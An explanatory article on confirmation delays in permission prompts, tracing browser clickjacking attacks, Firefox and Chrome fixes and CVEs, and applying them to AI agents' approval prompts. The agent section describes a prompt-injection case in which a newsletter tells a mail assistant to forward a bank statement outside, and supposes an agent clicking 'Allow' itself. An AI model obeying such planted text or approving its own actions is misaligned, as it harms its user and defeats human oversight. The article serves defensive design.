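# Confirmation delays on permission prompts, from browser clickjacking to AI agents that request sensitive access

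## Permission prompts, clickjacking and AI agents

A permission prompt is a dialog in which a browser or operating system asks a person to allow access to a device or to data. Most people have seen one when joining a video call in a browser, where a small box near the address bar asks them to allow use of the webcam. Since at least 2008, security researchers have shown that websites can trick people into pressing "Allow", and browser makers have built several defences in response. One is the activation delay, a short period after a prompt becomes visible during which its "Allow" button ignores input. Programs that run on language models now request comparable access to mailboxes, files and online accounts, and it is not obvious how much of the browser makers' work applies to them.

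### Who asks for the webcam, and what a click grants

When a script on a web page calls the function getUserMedia(), the browser must get the user's permission before it opens any camera or microphone, according to MDN's *MediaDevices*, a reference page for web developers. The function works only in a secure context, which for ordinary websites means an encrypted connection. Content from another site that sits in a frame inside the page can request access only if the surrounding page allows it. Users can ignore the prompt, which leaves the request pending.

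A site can request camera access, but the browser draws the permission dialog. Mozilla's *Media/getUserMedia/Desktop gUM UI*, a planning page for Firefox, reports that the getUserMedia() specification group required the browser alone to control both this dialog and the notice that the camera is running. The dialog is part of the browser-owned interface, the parts of the screen that the browser draws and a web page cannot alter. A site cannot add even a sentence to the dialog explaining why it wants the camera, so any explanation has to appear on the page. People often propose allowing such text with good intentions, according to Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance for the engineers who build Chrome, but the engineers avoid it because an attacker could use the space to persuade the user to grant access.

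Clicking "Allow" changes an entry in a list the browser keeps. W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a draft web standard, defines a permission as the user's decision to let a web application use a powerful feature, and gives it three states: "granted", "denied" and "prompt". In the "prompt" state, the user has not yet agreed, so the browser must ask or refuse. By default the decision applies to one origin, roughly one site address, so allowing one video service to use a feature does not allow another to use it.

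Permissions also differ in how long they last. Google's *Change site settings permissions* lists Chrome's current choices as "Allow this time", "Allow while visiting the site" and "Never allow". The second also covers future visits, although it sounds temporary. According to Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome*, a one-time grant ends when the person closes the page or leaves it for another, or after 16 hours at most. It also ends after the page has spent five minutes in a background tab, but the five minutes don't start while the camera is in use, when a red dot appears on the tab. Firefox makes one-time access the default, and Safari offers only one-time access for cameras, according to *One-time permissions are here to stay!* (Bruaroey, 2025).

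Bruaroey also notes that, for the sake of older websites, getUserMedia() does not require the user to click anything first, so a page in an open tab can call it at any time. If the site has no standing permission, that call brings up the prompt. The site therefore largely controls when the prompt appears, although the browser controls its design and position.

Google has begun to offer a stricter way for sites to request camera access. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) describes a camera button, available from Chrome 151 onwards, that sits inside the page but is controlled by the browser. The permission prompt appears only after a person clicks the button. The older function is still available.

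### The Flash webcam dialog

Clickjacking is tricking a person into clicking a control by hiding it, moving it or timing its appearance. The webcam was an early target. Before browsers had their own camera prompts, many sites accessed the camera through Flash Player, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and games, which had its own permission dialog and settings pages.

On 7 October 2008 Adobe warned that clickjacking affected Flash Player's "microphone and camera access dialog". Ferguson (2008) passed on this wording to a security mailing list the same day in *Adobe Issues Security Advisory on Flash Clickjacking*. Adobe (2008) rated the problem critical, thanked Robert Hansen, Jeremiah Grossman and several other researchers for reporting it, and fixed it in Flash Player 10.

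A working demonstration appeared the same day. Aharonovsky (2008), in *Malicious camera spying using ClickJacking*, presented a short browser game in which the player clicked on moving targets. The page also contained a frame holding the Flash Settings Manager, the Adobe web page where users controlled camera access. Some clicks were ordinary game clicks, but for others the game moved its own content behind the frame so that the click landed on a camera setting. By the end of the game, the player had given the attacker access to their webcam and microphone.

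The permission dialog disabled itself when a page tampered with its visibility, so Aharonovsky did not find the weakness he had expected there. The Settings Manager had no such protection, and NVD's *CVE-2008-4503 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists it as the vulnerable component. Adobe's first remedy was framebusting, which stops a page from working inside another site's frame.

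Adobe fixed the Settings Manager again in October 2011, and the researcher Egor Homakov later attacked the permission dialog itself. Softpedia's *Flash Player Clickjacking Flaw Allows Hackers to Hijack Your Webcam* describes his page, which showed a slideshow with a play button. The Flash dialog lay invisibly on top, so anyone who clicked play allowed access to the webcam. The exploit was unstable, but it worked in Chrome on the Mac and in Chromium on Linux.

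Flash was vulnerable in this way because its dialog appeared inside the web page, where the page's author could cover it or make it transparent. A prompt in the browser's own interface is much harder to hide, but some tricks still work against it. A more detailed account of what an attack has to break helps identify them.

### Three guarantees

In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) classify the known attacks by the guarantee each one takes away from the user.

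**Target display integrity** is the guarantee that people can fully see and recognise a control before they act on it. Homakov's invisible dialog violated it completely. An attacker can also violate it partially, such as by covering the recipient and amount on a PayPal checkout form while leaving the "Pay" button visible.

**Pointer integrity** means that people can rely on the cursor to show where their click will land. Huang and colleagues attacked it using the Flash webcam dialog as the target. Their page hides the real cursor and draws a fake one, which drifts further from the true position as the mouse moves. A loud video advertisement starts to play, with a "skip this ad" link. The person steers the fake cursor to the link and clicks while the real pointer is over "Allow" in the webcam dialog. The dialog is visible at the bottom of the page throughout, but the person is looking elsewhere.

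**Temporal integrity** is the guarantee that users have enough time to understand what they are about to click. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen, so an attacker can wait until someone has decided to click and then swap what is under the pointer before they do. In one version, the page asks for a double-click on a harmless button. After the first click, it opens a genuine Google window directly under the pointer that asks for access to the person's account. The second click grants that access, which in this case exposed the person's email. Google already barred other sites from putting that window in a frame, but this didn't stop the attack because it used a separate pop-up.

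Browser-owned prompts are vulnerable mainly in this third way. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, 2020) demonstrates the attack with a basketball game. The player lifts a ball towards the net by clicking a blue button as fast as possible, and after at least eight very quick clicks in a row the game requests the webcam. The button is positioned so that when the browser's dialog opens in its usual place, "Allow" appears right under the pointer. The dialog and cursor are both genuine and fully visible, but the player has no time to stop. In the keyboard version, known in Chromium as keyjacking, a page gets someone to press Enter repeatedly, then triggers a dialog whose accept button is already selected.

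A stray click is a click or keystroke that lands on a prompt when the person meant it for something else. The activation delay is meant to block stray clicks by making the button ignore input for a moment, which also gives the person a chance to notice the prompt. The delay alone does not make an invisible dialog visible or correct a false cursor position.

### Where clickjacking ends

Some people mean to press "Allow" but have been fooled into doing so. Huang and colleagues deliberately exclude these cases from their defence. They attribute them to a social engineering attacker, who can succeed even against a system with no flaws in its design or construction. In their example, an attacker surrounds a Facebook "Like" button with pictures from a charity's website. The attacker doesn't hide, move or change the button, but the visitor clicks it believing that this will express support for the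 charity, when it actually endorses the attacker's page.

A click is knowing if the person has seen the prompt and means to press the button, whether or not they understand the request. The visitor to the fake charity page and someone who reads the browser's prompt carefully before letting a fraudulent "video support" site use the camera both make knowing clicks.

Huang and colleagues judge clickjacking by whether the system showed the person the real control, with the real pointer, for long enough. A deliberate click can therefore still count as clickjacking. The PayPal customer who cannot see the amount means to press "Pay", but the attacker has interfered with the form itself. If the system showed everything properly and the person still misjudged the request, the problem is what the person believed. Software can repair the display and the timing, but correcting a mistaken belief is much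 harder, and an extra half-second in front of the charity pictures is unlikely to do it.

### An assistant with a mailbox

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Willison (2025) defines it similarly in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

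Suppose someone asks such an assistant to sort a mailbox by filing the receipts, clearing out old newsletters and flagging whatever needs a reply. The assistant has tools, which are functions it can call to list, open, move, delete and send messages. The model produces only text. It can express the intent to call a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts it, but the harness has to make the call. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes its actions, applies permission rules and shows approval prompts. In the mailbox example, the model writes a request to list the unread messages. The harness fetches the list and adds it to the model's input, the model writes its next request, and the loop continues until the sorting is finished.

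The harness can also stop the loop and show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks a person to allow the agent's next action. A mail assistant might move messages between folders without asking, but ask before deleting 200 of them or sending anything in the user's name. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked for approval each time before writing to a file, running a command on the computer or using the network. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, treats the choice of which actions need approval as a governance decision as much as a technical one, and recommends that institutions write it down.

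An AI agent's approval prompt looks like a browser's webcam prompt, with a short description and a button to accept, but the person has to read more and can make more mistakes. Permission to use the camera means much the same thing on every site, whereas permission to send a message may be harmless or very damaging, depending on the recipient and the attachment.

An assistant with access to email also reads messages from third parties, since anyone can write to the user. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that leads an agent to follow someone other than its user. A newsletter might include a line in tiny print telling any assistant that opens it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The user's request and the newsletter both reach the model as text, so the model may treat the line as an instruction. Developers have not solved this problem, and in June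 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) still described defence against prompt injection as ongoing work.

An approval prompt may not protect that user. If it opens while they are typing a reply, the Enter key meant for the reply may accept a deletion, a kind of accident browser makers already know about. They may also read the request to forward the statement, find it plausible and knowingly approve it. If the agent can operate the mouse and keyboard, it might press "Allow" itself. And someone who has already accepted forty harmless requests that day may accept the next without reading it. Psychologists and security researchers call this loss of attention through repetition habituation.

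A designer could respond with a cooling-off period, which delays access for minutes, hours or days after the request, far longer than any browser's delay. This leaves the user time to check with someone else or change their mind. Browser makers designed the much shorter activation delay to stop a web page from getting a user to click on a prompt before they can react to it, which a mail assistant usually has no reason to do.

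## How the activation delay works

In 2002 Jesse Ruderman, a volunteer on Mozilla's browser project, reported that a website could get people to install software if it could predict where and when they would click. His report, *pop up XPInstall/security dialog when user is about to click*, is number 162020 in Mozilla's bug tracker. XPInstall installed extensions in Mozilla's browsers. A site could open the confirmation dialog at any time, and one click on "Yes" let the site run any code on the visitor's computer.

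Ruderman suggested several games that would make clicks and key presses predictable. In one, the player picks up objects by clicking them while the page measures how fast the mouse moves. Once the speed settles, the page opens the dialog just before a click. In another, the player holds down a key to fire a weapon. A page could also show fake pop-up ads, time how quickly the visitor closes the first few, and then open a real dialog in the same place. Ruderman attached a working double-clicking game. In its third round, the first click opened a security dialog where the second click was about to land.

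Mozilla kept the report private for about two years. On 7 July 2004, *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) described the problem on a public mailing list and included a version of the attack that needed only the keyboard. The page asks visitors to type the word "only" to prove that they are human. When they type the "n", the page requests an installation, which opens a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The "y" at the end of the word then presses "Yes".

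Other browsers had the same weakness. Ruderman tested Internet Explorer on himself by repeatedly removing and reinstalling a search toolbar. He first pressed "y" as fast as he could once the dialog appeared, then did the same with the mouse. In the last test, knowing the dialog was coming, he clicked repeatedly where the "Yes" button would appear and tried to stop when he noticed the dialog. The toolbar was installed all three times.

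### Why Mozilla chose a delay

Ruderman listed three possible fixes in his first report and said they all "suck". Other contributors soon added two more. A good fix had to stop both the double-click attack and the typed-word attack, which ruled out some otherwise sensible ideas.

Dan Veditz, who took on the bug, suggested opening the dialog at a random spot on the screen. Ruderman replied that this would make the attack less reliable but not impossible, and wouldn't stop attacks that used the keyboard. He also thought a dialog that jumped around would make the browser look broken, while a delay would only make it look slow.

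Another contributor wanted a checkbox that people had to tick before they could install anything. This would stop most accidental clicks, but a page could still teach someone the necessary keystrokes. Ruderman's example was a game about deleting spam as fast as possible with the Tab key and the space bar, the same keys that would tick the box and press the button. The contributor answered that Mozilla should not reject "a reasonable 80% solution" for being incomplete. Ruderman thought the delay was more effective and less annoying than the checkbox.

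One of his own ideas was to let the person accept immediately but delay the installation for five seconds, with a "Cancel" button on screen. He worried that someone who had accepted by accident might not realise there was anything to cancel.

The most serious alternative to the delay was a message in the status bar, the strip along the bottom of the browser window. A site's request would produce only this message, and the dialog would open after the person clicked it. Ruderman could not see how someone would open the dialog with a keyboard, but he still proposed the idea in 2004 because it would spare people the wait. Google's new camera button works in much the same way, bringing up the permission prompt only after a click.

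The delay worked for both the mouse and the keyboard without adding a step. Ruderman proposed a delay of about a second, starting when the dialog gained focus (became the active window). He chose focus rather than first appearance because a site could otherwise open the dialog behind another window, wait out the delay, and then close the front window at a convenient moment. Veditz's 2004 patch made the delay two seconds. His first version also disabled the "Cancel" button, but he changed this after Ruderman objected that people should always be able to cancel.

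### Time to react

In *Race conditions in security dialogs*, the version of the disclosure on his blog Squarefree, Ruderman complained that some Firefox users were setting the delay to zero because they thought its only purpose was to make everyone read the dialog. He was surprised that they could not work out the attack from the fix. He also wrote that experienced users were the most exposed, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

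Two readers replied that they had made the same mistake, and both had good reasons. One took the countdown on Firefox's disabled button as an instruction to go back and read the warning. The other pointed out that software usually makes people wait to get them either to pay or to read, and he suggested adding a line of text to explain that the countdown was there to prevent a double-click attack.

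The delay only has to cover a person's reaction time, so a short one can work even if nobody reads the prompt. Ruderman called extra reading "a good side effect" of the early two-second version, but a half-second delay allows very little of it, since most people read only about two words in that time.

### The rule

Let *d* be the length of the delay and *t*₀ the time from which the browser counts. The complete rule has four steps:

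1. When the prompt becomes visible, set *t*₀ to the current time.
2. Set *t*₀ to the current time again whenever the prompt regains focus, moves, or comes out from behind something that covered it.
3. When someone presses "Allow" at time *t*, grant access only if *t* − *t*₀ ≥ *d*. Otherwise ignore the press and leave the prompt open.
4. When someone presses "Cancel", close the prompt at once.

A 2017 Mozilla bug report by aswan, *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, explains that people cannot start to react to a prompt until they see it, so any delay before then is useless. Firefox's prompts used to disappear when their window lost focus. Once Mozilla made them stay open, the browser had to restart the delay each time the person returned to the window.

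Suppose *d* is 500 milliseconds and a page opens a camera prompt on the first click of a double-click. The second click lands on "Allow" 180 milliseconds later, and the browser ignores it because the delay hasn't ended. The prompt stays open, so a person who wants to use the camera can press "Allow" a moment later.

The second step matters when the prompt opens out of sight. In the next example, another window covers the prompt for two seconds, then closes just as the person clicks in that window.

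| Time | Event | If the timer never restarts | If the timer restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The prompt opens behind another window | Counting starts | Counting starts |
| 500 ms | The prompt is still covered | "Allow" becomes active | "Allow" becomes active |
| 2,000 ms | The covering window closes | "Allow" stays active | "Allow" becomes inactive |
| 2,150 ms | A click lands on "Allow" | The site gets access | The browser ignores the click |
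| 2,500 ms | The prompt has been visible for 500 ms | | "Allow" becomes active again |

In both columns the person has had 150 milliseconds to notice the prompt. Without the restart, the browser counts 2,150.

The fourth step is there because a stray click on "Allow" can start the camera, while after a stray click on "Cancel" the person may have to ask for the camera again. Firefox no longer applies this step everywhere. In a September 2025 copy of Mozilla's source code for these prompts, the delay covers "Allow", the refusing button and the Escape key. A June 2026 copy of Mozilla's tests includes a way to exempt individual buttons, but the delay still applies to a refusing button without the exemption. Firefox's separate dialog for confirming file uploads does follow Ruderman's original principle. A test in the code of the Tor Project, whose browser is based on Firefox, checks that "Upload"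 is disabled at first while "Cancel" works immediately.

Firefox has also added its own rule that a click that arrives too early restarts the timer, so in the double-click example "Allow" would become active at 680 milliseconds instead of 500. This stops a page from getting permission by having someone click continuously until one click falls just after the delay ends.

Browsers have some protection besides the delay when a prompt appears while someone is typing a word. Firefox's prompts normally leave the keyboard focus in the page, so the remaining letters go where the person was typing. Chromium's guidance for Chrome's engineers also warns against preselecting the accept button, because that makes keyjacking easier.

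### How long browsers wait

| Prompt | Activation delay |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's installation and script-permission dialogs, 2004 | 2 seconds |
| Firefox's extension installation dialog, 2004 | 3 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 6, the "Run" button for downloaded programs | About 1 second |
| Firefox's permission prompts, including the camera | 500 milliseconds |
| Firefox's permission prompts during a full-screen change | About 2.5 seconds |
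| Chrome's dialogs | 500 milliseconds |
| Chrome's full-page warnings | 3 seconds |

The 2004 figure for Firefox comes from Ruderman's disclosure, although some users at the time described the wait as two seconds. In 2023 alisyarief.404 claimed in *Firefox Browser Desktop Permission Prompt Tapjacking* that the webcam prompt was unprotected. A Mozilla developer temporarily raised the delay to five seconds and found that the buttons stayed inactive for all five, confirming that the webcam prompt has the same delay as Firefox's other prompts.

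Chromium describes three seconds as long enough for people to notice a full-page warning without disrupting them much, and 500 milliseconds as more practical for something small. Shared code in Chrome discards input for the first 500 milliseconds after a sensitive dialog appears. Chromium recommends this code where requiring two clicks in different places is not feasible.

Mozilla chose its original delay of two seconds without measuring anything, and Ruderman later called the value "more or less arbitrary". He had already explained in 2004 that the shortest safe delay would be hard to find by experiment, because the experimenters would have to do everything an attacker could do to slow people down. For example, they might give people a complicated task and make new rectangles appear every second so that a dialog was less surprising.

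The current 500-millisecond delay is also disputed. In the discussion that aswan opened in 2017, a Mozilla engineer worried that it was too short and preferred the 1,000 milliseconds that Firefox then used for another kind of dialog. He saw no reason to have two values, since "reaction time is reaction time". Mozilla nevertheless kept the shorter delay for permission prompts. According to the testing instructions in *Bug 1903187*, a 2024 Mozilla report, nobody should be able to accept a prompt during its first 500 milliseconds.

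### Timers that started too early

The comparison in step three is a single subtraction, but working out when the person could first see the prompt is much harder. Most of the flaws in Firefox's delay have come from getting that time wrong. Researchers have reported many of them since 2023, and the serious ones have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of security flaws.

The delay can fail if Firefox's start time for a prompt is missing or outdated. In Mozilla's *Bug 1826116* (CVE-2023-32207), an attack that the delay on permission prompts should have blocked was working. The check was still in the code, but Firefox had not recorded when it showed the prompt, so it accepted the click. After the fix, Firefox recorded the time but did not update it when it showed the same prompt again. Mozilla fixed that flaw in *Bug 1839073* (CVE-2023-4047).

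In Firefox on Windows, an animation could hide a permission prompt for most of its activation delay. When Firefox leaves full-screen mode, the screen fades to black for about 400 milliseconds. The researcher sas.kunz found, in *Clickjacking of permission prompts for camera, microphone, geolocation via full screen*, that a page could bring up a prompt during the fade (CVE-2023-6206). The 500-millisecond timer worked as designed but kept running during the fade, so a person who kept clicking in the same place might have only 100 milliseconds to see the prompt before "Allow" became active.

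Mozilla's developers considered removing the fade, but a slow computer might still take a while to redraw the screen. They also considered leaving the page in full-screen mode, as Chrome did while bringing back its own toolbar, but Firefox had stopped allowing prompts in full-screen mode because scam sites exploited them. They chose a longer wait as a quick fix and planned to hold the prompt back until the transition had finished. The current code starts the normal delay two seconds later, for a total wait of 2.5 seconds. Firefox does the same when a page captures the mouse pointer, as many games do.

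Within weeks, another researcher, haxatron1, found a way around the longer delay. In *PopupNotifications clickjacking by obscuring notification via full screen exit transition*, haxatron1 worked out the earlier attack from Mozilla's short public notice and varied it. Firefox extended the delay only when the prompt itself caused the browser to leave full-screen mode, so haxatron1's page made the browser leave it for another reason. Mozilla then changed Firefox to monitor all full-screen transitions and restart the timer after an early click. It rated the flaw moderate because the victim had to keep clicking for a long time.

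The second change also fixed CVE-2023-6867, in which a small pop-up window covered the prompt. When the person quickly clicked a button in the pop-up, it closed and left the pointer over "Allow". According to Tenable's *CVE-2023-6867*, a click took about as long to close the pop-up as the delay lasted. A Mozilla developer first thought that 500 milliseconds was too short. In the discussion of *PopupNotifications Clickjacking*, also reported by sas.kunz, another developer argued that the timer should not have been running while the person was using a different window.

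That discussion shows why step two is difficult. The developers had no reliable way to find out whether the person had seen the prompt. On macOS and Linux, the operating system could report only whether something covered a window completely, and on Linux even this did not work for the small panels that hold prompts. Firefox therefore relies mainly on focus, which is easier to detect but shows only which window is active.

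Activation delays have also failed because of problems with window focus. NVD describes CVE-2024-2609 as a delay that could expire while the window was not in focus. In the original report, fazim.pentester's *Firefox external protocol handler prompt is vulnerable to clickjacking*, a page used a hidden window to raise a prompt asking whether to open another application. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 124. In 2002, Ruderman had described a dialog hidden behind another window as his reason for starting the delay when the dialog gains focus. In Mozilla's *Bug 1886082* (CVE-2024-4768), Windows showed its own security key setup dialog in front of the browser. Firefox continued to treat its window as active, so it received no signal to restart the timer when the person returned.

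In Mozilla's tests, its 2017 fix worked on Windows and macOS but not on Linux, where Firefox processed the click before the event marking its window as active. The September 2025 code avoids this problem by ignoring any click on a prompt in an inactive window and bringing the window forward instead.

Some prompts had no delay. Firefox for Android let people accept permission prompts immediately until Mozilla fixed *Bug 1836786* (CVE-2024-6605) in 2024. On the desktop, NVD's *CVE-2025-6434* describes a missing delay on the page where people can make an exception to HTTPS-Only, a setting that blocks unencrypted websites. Mozilla added the delay in Firefox 140.

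Two other flaws from 2025 affected phones. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1939* (2025) describes how an animation that plays when another Android app opens a web page could hide what the person was tapping. Mozilla's *Bug 1908488* (CVE-2025-1940) describes how a page's selection menu could interfere with a prompt. The researcher who reported the second flaw suggested restarting the timer whenever the prompt lost focus, the same remedy desktop Firefox had needed.

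Mozilla was still fixing clickjacking flaws in 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-74978* records one, fixed in Firefox 154. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84139* (2026) records another, published on 1 September and fixed in Firefox 155. The notices name the affected components but do not explain the attacks, so the flaws may be unrelated to the activation delay.

A third problem, from 2026, came from the fix for one attack. Each early click restarted the delay, so someone who kept clicking could never close the prompt. Mozilla's June 2026 tests therefore limit the total extension to 20 times the normal delay, or ten seconds when the delay is 500 milliseconds. This limit gives an attacker a small opening if the victim keeps clicking without a break for that long.

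### Annoyance and accessibility

People objected to the wait from the start. In *Reduce security dialog delay to 1 second, and fade in install button* (2008), a Firefox user called spymac.sucks argued that half a second was enough to stop an accidental double-click and that two seconds became tiresome when installing several extensions. Some Mozilla contributors defended the longer wait because it gave people time to read. The user called this wrongheaded and compared it to the security prompts in Windows Vista.

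Mozilla at first refused to shorten the two-second delay. It conceded that two seconds was arbitrary but said that, without data, 1.5 seconds would be almost as arbitrary. It added that people rarely install extensions and that anyone bothered by the delay could change it in a hidden setting. Ruderman disliked the argument about the hidden setting because most people who found it set the delay to zero, which removed the protection.

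In a 2010 request titled *Remove redundant install delay (undo fix for Bug 162020)*, another user, terrell.kelley, asked Mozilla to drop the delay. By then Firefox showed a warning in one part of the screen before it opened the installation dialog in another, so an attacker needed two misplaced clicks from the user. Mozilla replied that this might be enough for someone using only a mouse, but not for someone using a touch screen or a mouse and keyboard together. It added that Chrome also made people wait, by sliding the dialog in on a Mac and opening it slowly on Windows.

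Kelley had not noticed Chrome's delay until Mozilla mentioned it, and thought this was the point, because people expect to wait for an animation to finish but expect a fully drawn dialog to work. Mozilla replied that Chrome's method took longer than a short delay would, but agreed that it seemed faster. Mozilla planned to reduce its own wait to one second and replace the countdown with a button that faded in, but it retired the dialog first.

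Its permission prompts now show an "Allow" button that looks normal from the start but does nothing if someone presses it too soon. An engineer explained in the 2017 discussion that making the button look disabled added no security. A person who wants to use the camera has usually just clicked something on the page, and the delay will be over by the time they move the pointer to the prompt.

The delay works less well for people who are quick or expect the prompt. Mozilla's *Bug 1819095* concerns a Firefox message that used the same buttons. Statistics for the message showed individual people accepting it several times. A developer traced this to the delay and suggested showing the message's buttons as disabled. Frequent prompts make the problem worse. While discussing the full-screen attacks, one Mozilla developer pointed out that someone with five video meetings a day will press "Allow"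 very quickly, and that a much longer wait would frustrate them for no benefit.

Ruderman himself raised a more difficult objection about accessibility. A few years after his first report, he opened another, *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else*, in which he said that the delay conflicted with a W3C guideline on interaction that does not depend on timing. He took this as a sign that the delay might not adequately protect disabled people. Another contributor said that the countdown confused screen reader users because the text kept changing inside a disabled button. Removing the countdown fixed that problem, but not the one Ruderman raised. The half-second delay is based on someone who sees the prompt as soon as it appears. A screen reader may not have finished announcing the prompt when the delay ends, and a person who reacts slowly may still be completing a movement they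 began before the prompt opened.

Ruderman also listed people who would not be looking at the screen, such as someone watching the keyboard while learning to type, or someone copying a paragraph from a printed manual to prove to a site that they own it. A longer delay would help them little, because the dialog can be in plain view for several seconds before they look up. He proposed requiring a deliberate action instead, such as a keyboard shortcut reserved for accepting an installation, which nobody would press by accident during a game. The shortcut would also have let people install many extensions without waiting. Others suggested retyping a random string, or a button that would work only if the pointer had entered it from outside. Mozilla never adopted the shortcut, and Ruderman's second report is still open.

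## Visual separation, pointer movement and second clicks

Ruderman wanted to replace the delay with a deliberate action, and Chrome's engineers now give similar advice. Chromium's guidance recommends that a new permission prompt require two clicks in different places if possible, because it is much harder for a page to trick someone into making both. It also covers where a prompt appears, what can overlap it and who writes its text, which a timer can't control.

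### Keeping the page out of the prompt

Browser engineers call the boundary between the browser-owned interface and the page below it the "line of death". A trustworthy prompt should sit above the line or at least overlap it. Chromium's research found that users don't understand this boundary well. They rely more on familiarity and on cues such as logos and account names, so Chromium advises engineers to reuse existing designs.

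Covering part of a real permission prompt is much more dangerous than drawing a fake one. If someone clicks "Allow" on a page's copy of the webcam prompt, the site gains no access to the camera. But if a malicious site requests the camera and covers its own address in the real prompt with that of a video service the person trusts, they might read the prompt carefully and still let the wrong site use the camera. An activation delay doesn't prevent this, because the person isn't clicking in a hurry. Chromium therefore tells engineers to make sure that page content cannot cover any part of a prompt.

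The rule against text written by the requesting site addresses a similar risk. If a fraudulent medical site could add "so that your doctor can see you" to the camera prompt, people could easily mistake the words for the browser's own. If the words appear on the page instead, people at least have a chance of recognising them as the site's. The rule also stops honest sites from explaining their requests in the prompt, where people make the decision.

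A permission prompt still has to show one piece of text chosen by the site, its address. Chromium advises particular care with addresses and asks engineers to consider what happens when outside text is unusually long or contains unexpected characters.

These rules, like the one against preselected accept buttons, apply to new designs, and some older parts of Chrome do not follow them. The Chromium team considers clickjacking between websites mostly under control but acknowledges that many of the browser's own prompts are still vulnerable.

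### Moving the pointer out and back

Under a rule called pointer re-entry, if a control appears underneath the pointer, the browser ignores clicks on it until the pointer has left the control and come back. Huang and colleagues proposed this in their 2012 paper on clickjacking, and a contributor to Ruderman's second bug report suggested something similar.

In the basketball game described earlier, a half-second delay alone blocks only the first few clicks on "Allow", so a player who keeps clicking can still grant access. If the browser requires pointer re-entry instead, no click counts, however long the player continues, because the mouse has not moved off the button. Browser designers therefore don't have to estimate how quickly people react.

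The rule only works with a visible pointer. A finger on a touch screen doesn't hover over a button before pressing it, and someone using a keyboard has no pointer to move. A game could also have the player move back and forth between two targets, which might carry the pointer out of the button and back in.

Padding is empty space around a sensitive control. If "Allow" is right next to something the page is designed to make people click, a hurried click that misses by a few pixels can land on it. With enough padding, the same click lands on nothing. Padding also makes it easier to see whether the pointer is over the control or the surrounding page. Huang and colleagues focused mainly on controls embedded in other sites' pages, such as Facebook's "Like" button, where whoever builds the surrounding page chooses what goes next to them.

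### A permission button inside the page

Google faced the same problem when it designed the permission element, the forerunner of its new camera button. A site places the element in its page, but the browser draws and labels it. Google wanted the element because ordinary prompts often appear far from where people are looking, and because people who had blocked a site struggled to unblock it. Google had also tried showing requests as a small label in the address bar, which interrupted people less, but the share of requests that people granted fell from 20% to below 1%, according to W3C's *Permission Element* (2023), the minutes of a discussion at the standards body's annual meeting.

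Some browser features require a click somewhere on the page before a prompt can appear. That click is weak evidence that the person wants the prompt, since they may just be clicking in frustration at a slow page, as Chrome for Developers' *An origin trial for a new HTML &lt;permission&gt; element* points out. A click on a button that the browser has labelled "Use camera" is stronger evidence, because the label shows what the person was responding to.

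This only works if people can see and read the button, so the browser restricts its appearance. A site can choose the colours, but the text and background must have a contrast ratio of at least 3 to 1, and neither can be transparent. The browser also sets minimum and maximum text sizes. The site can move the button or enlarge it in proportion, but cannot distort it. It can choose the language of the label but not the words. The browser corrects some forbidden settings, such as negative margins, which could make the button overlap other content, and disables the button for other violations.

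The browser also monitors what happens around the button. In Chrome, at least 90% of it must have been visible for at least 100 milliseconds, according to Chromium's *Technical README*. Vogelheim, in *The HTML Permission Elements*, the current draft specification, sets out a longer list of conditions that stop the button from working:

| Condition | When the button works again |
|---|---|
| The site has just added the button to the page | After 500 ms |
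| The button has just moved | After 500 ms |
| Something covers part of the button | 500 ms after it is fully visible |
| Part of the button is outside the visible area | 500 ms after it is fully in view |
| The styling breaks a rule that disables the button | 500 ms after the site corrects it |
| The page already has three buttons for the same permission | 500 ms after the site removes one of them |
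| The button is inside a fenced frame, a type of isolated embedded page | Never |

These conditions block several of the attacks described earlier. If a page hides the button behind a picture of a play button, as Homakov did with the Flash dialog, the button stops working. If the page slides the button under the pointer between the two clicks of a double-click, the browser ignores the second click because it arrives too soon. It also ignores clicks that the page's own script generates. The limit of three stops a site from tiling the page with camera buttons so that a click almost anywhere would land on one.

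If a site has no camera permission yet, a valid click on the button opens a second dialog, drawn by the browser, where the person must click "Allow" before the camera can turn on. In 2023 Google planned to dim the whole page and put this dialog in the middle. The desktop version that Chromium describes is a bubble attached to the button, while Android shows a separate dialog. If the person previously blocked the site, the dialog offers to keep blocking it or to allow access this time.

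Two clicks are safer than one, but these two are closer together than Chrome's general guidance recommends. The site chooses where the button goes, and on desktop the dialog opens beside it, so the site can partly predict where the second click must land. The dialog therefore still needs its own protection against stray clicks.

### What the trials measured

Google tested the element on live websites, and the published results are mostly about people who had blocked access and later wanted to restore it. Viana and Le report that Cisco found that about 10% of people who had first refused later granted access through the older prompts, compared with more than 65% through the new button. At the Brazilian property site ZapImóveis, 54.4% of people who had previously refused location access granted it when they later tried to use a feature that needed it, according to Chrome for Developers' *Rethink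 web permissions* (2025). That figure comes from an experiment that gave the button to only some users. Zoom gave the button to everyone joining a meeting from desktop Chrome, and camera and microphone failures fell by 46.9% compared with before.

The button clearly made it easier to grant access. None of these figures counts accidental grants, so they can't show how well the restrictions prevent clickjacking. Early results in W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) also show people taking 25% to 30% less time to decide, which could mean they understood the request better or thought about it less. At the 2023 meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla objected to treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of good design, since people who refuse may be using the prompt as intended. Marian Harbach of Google agreed and replied that the aim was to ask at the right time.

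### From one element to several

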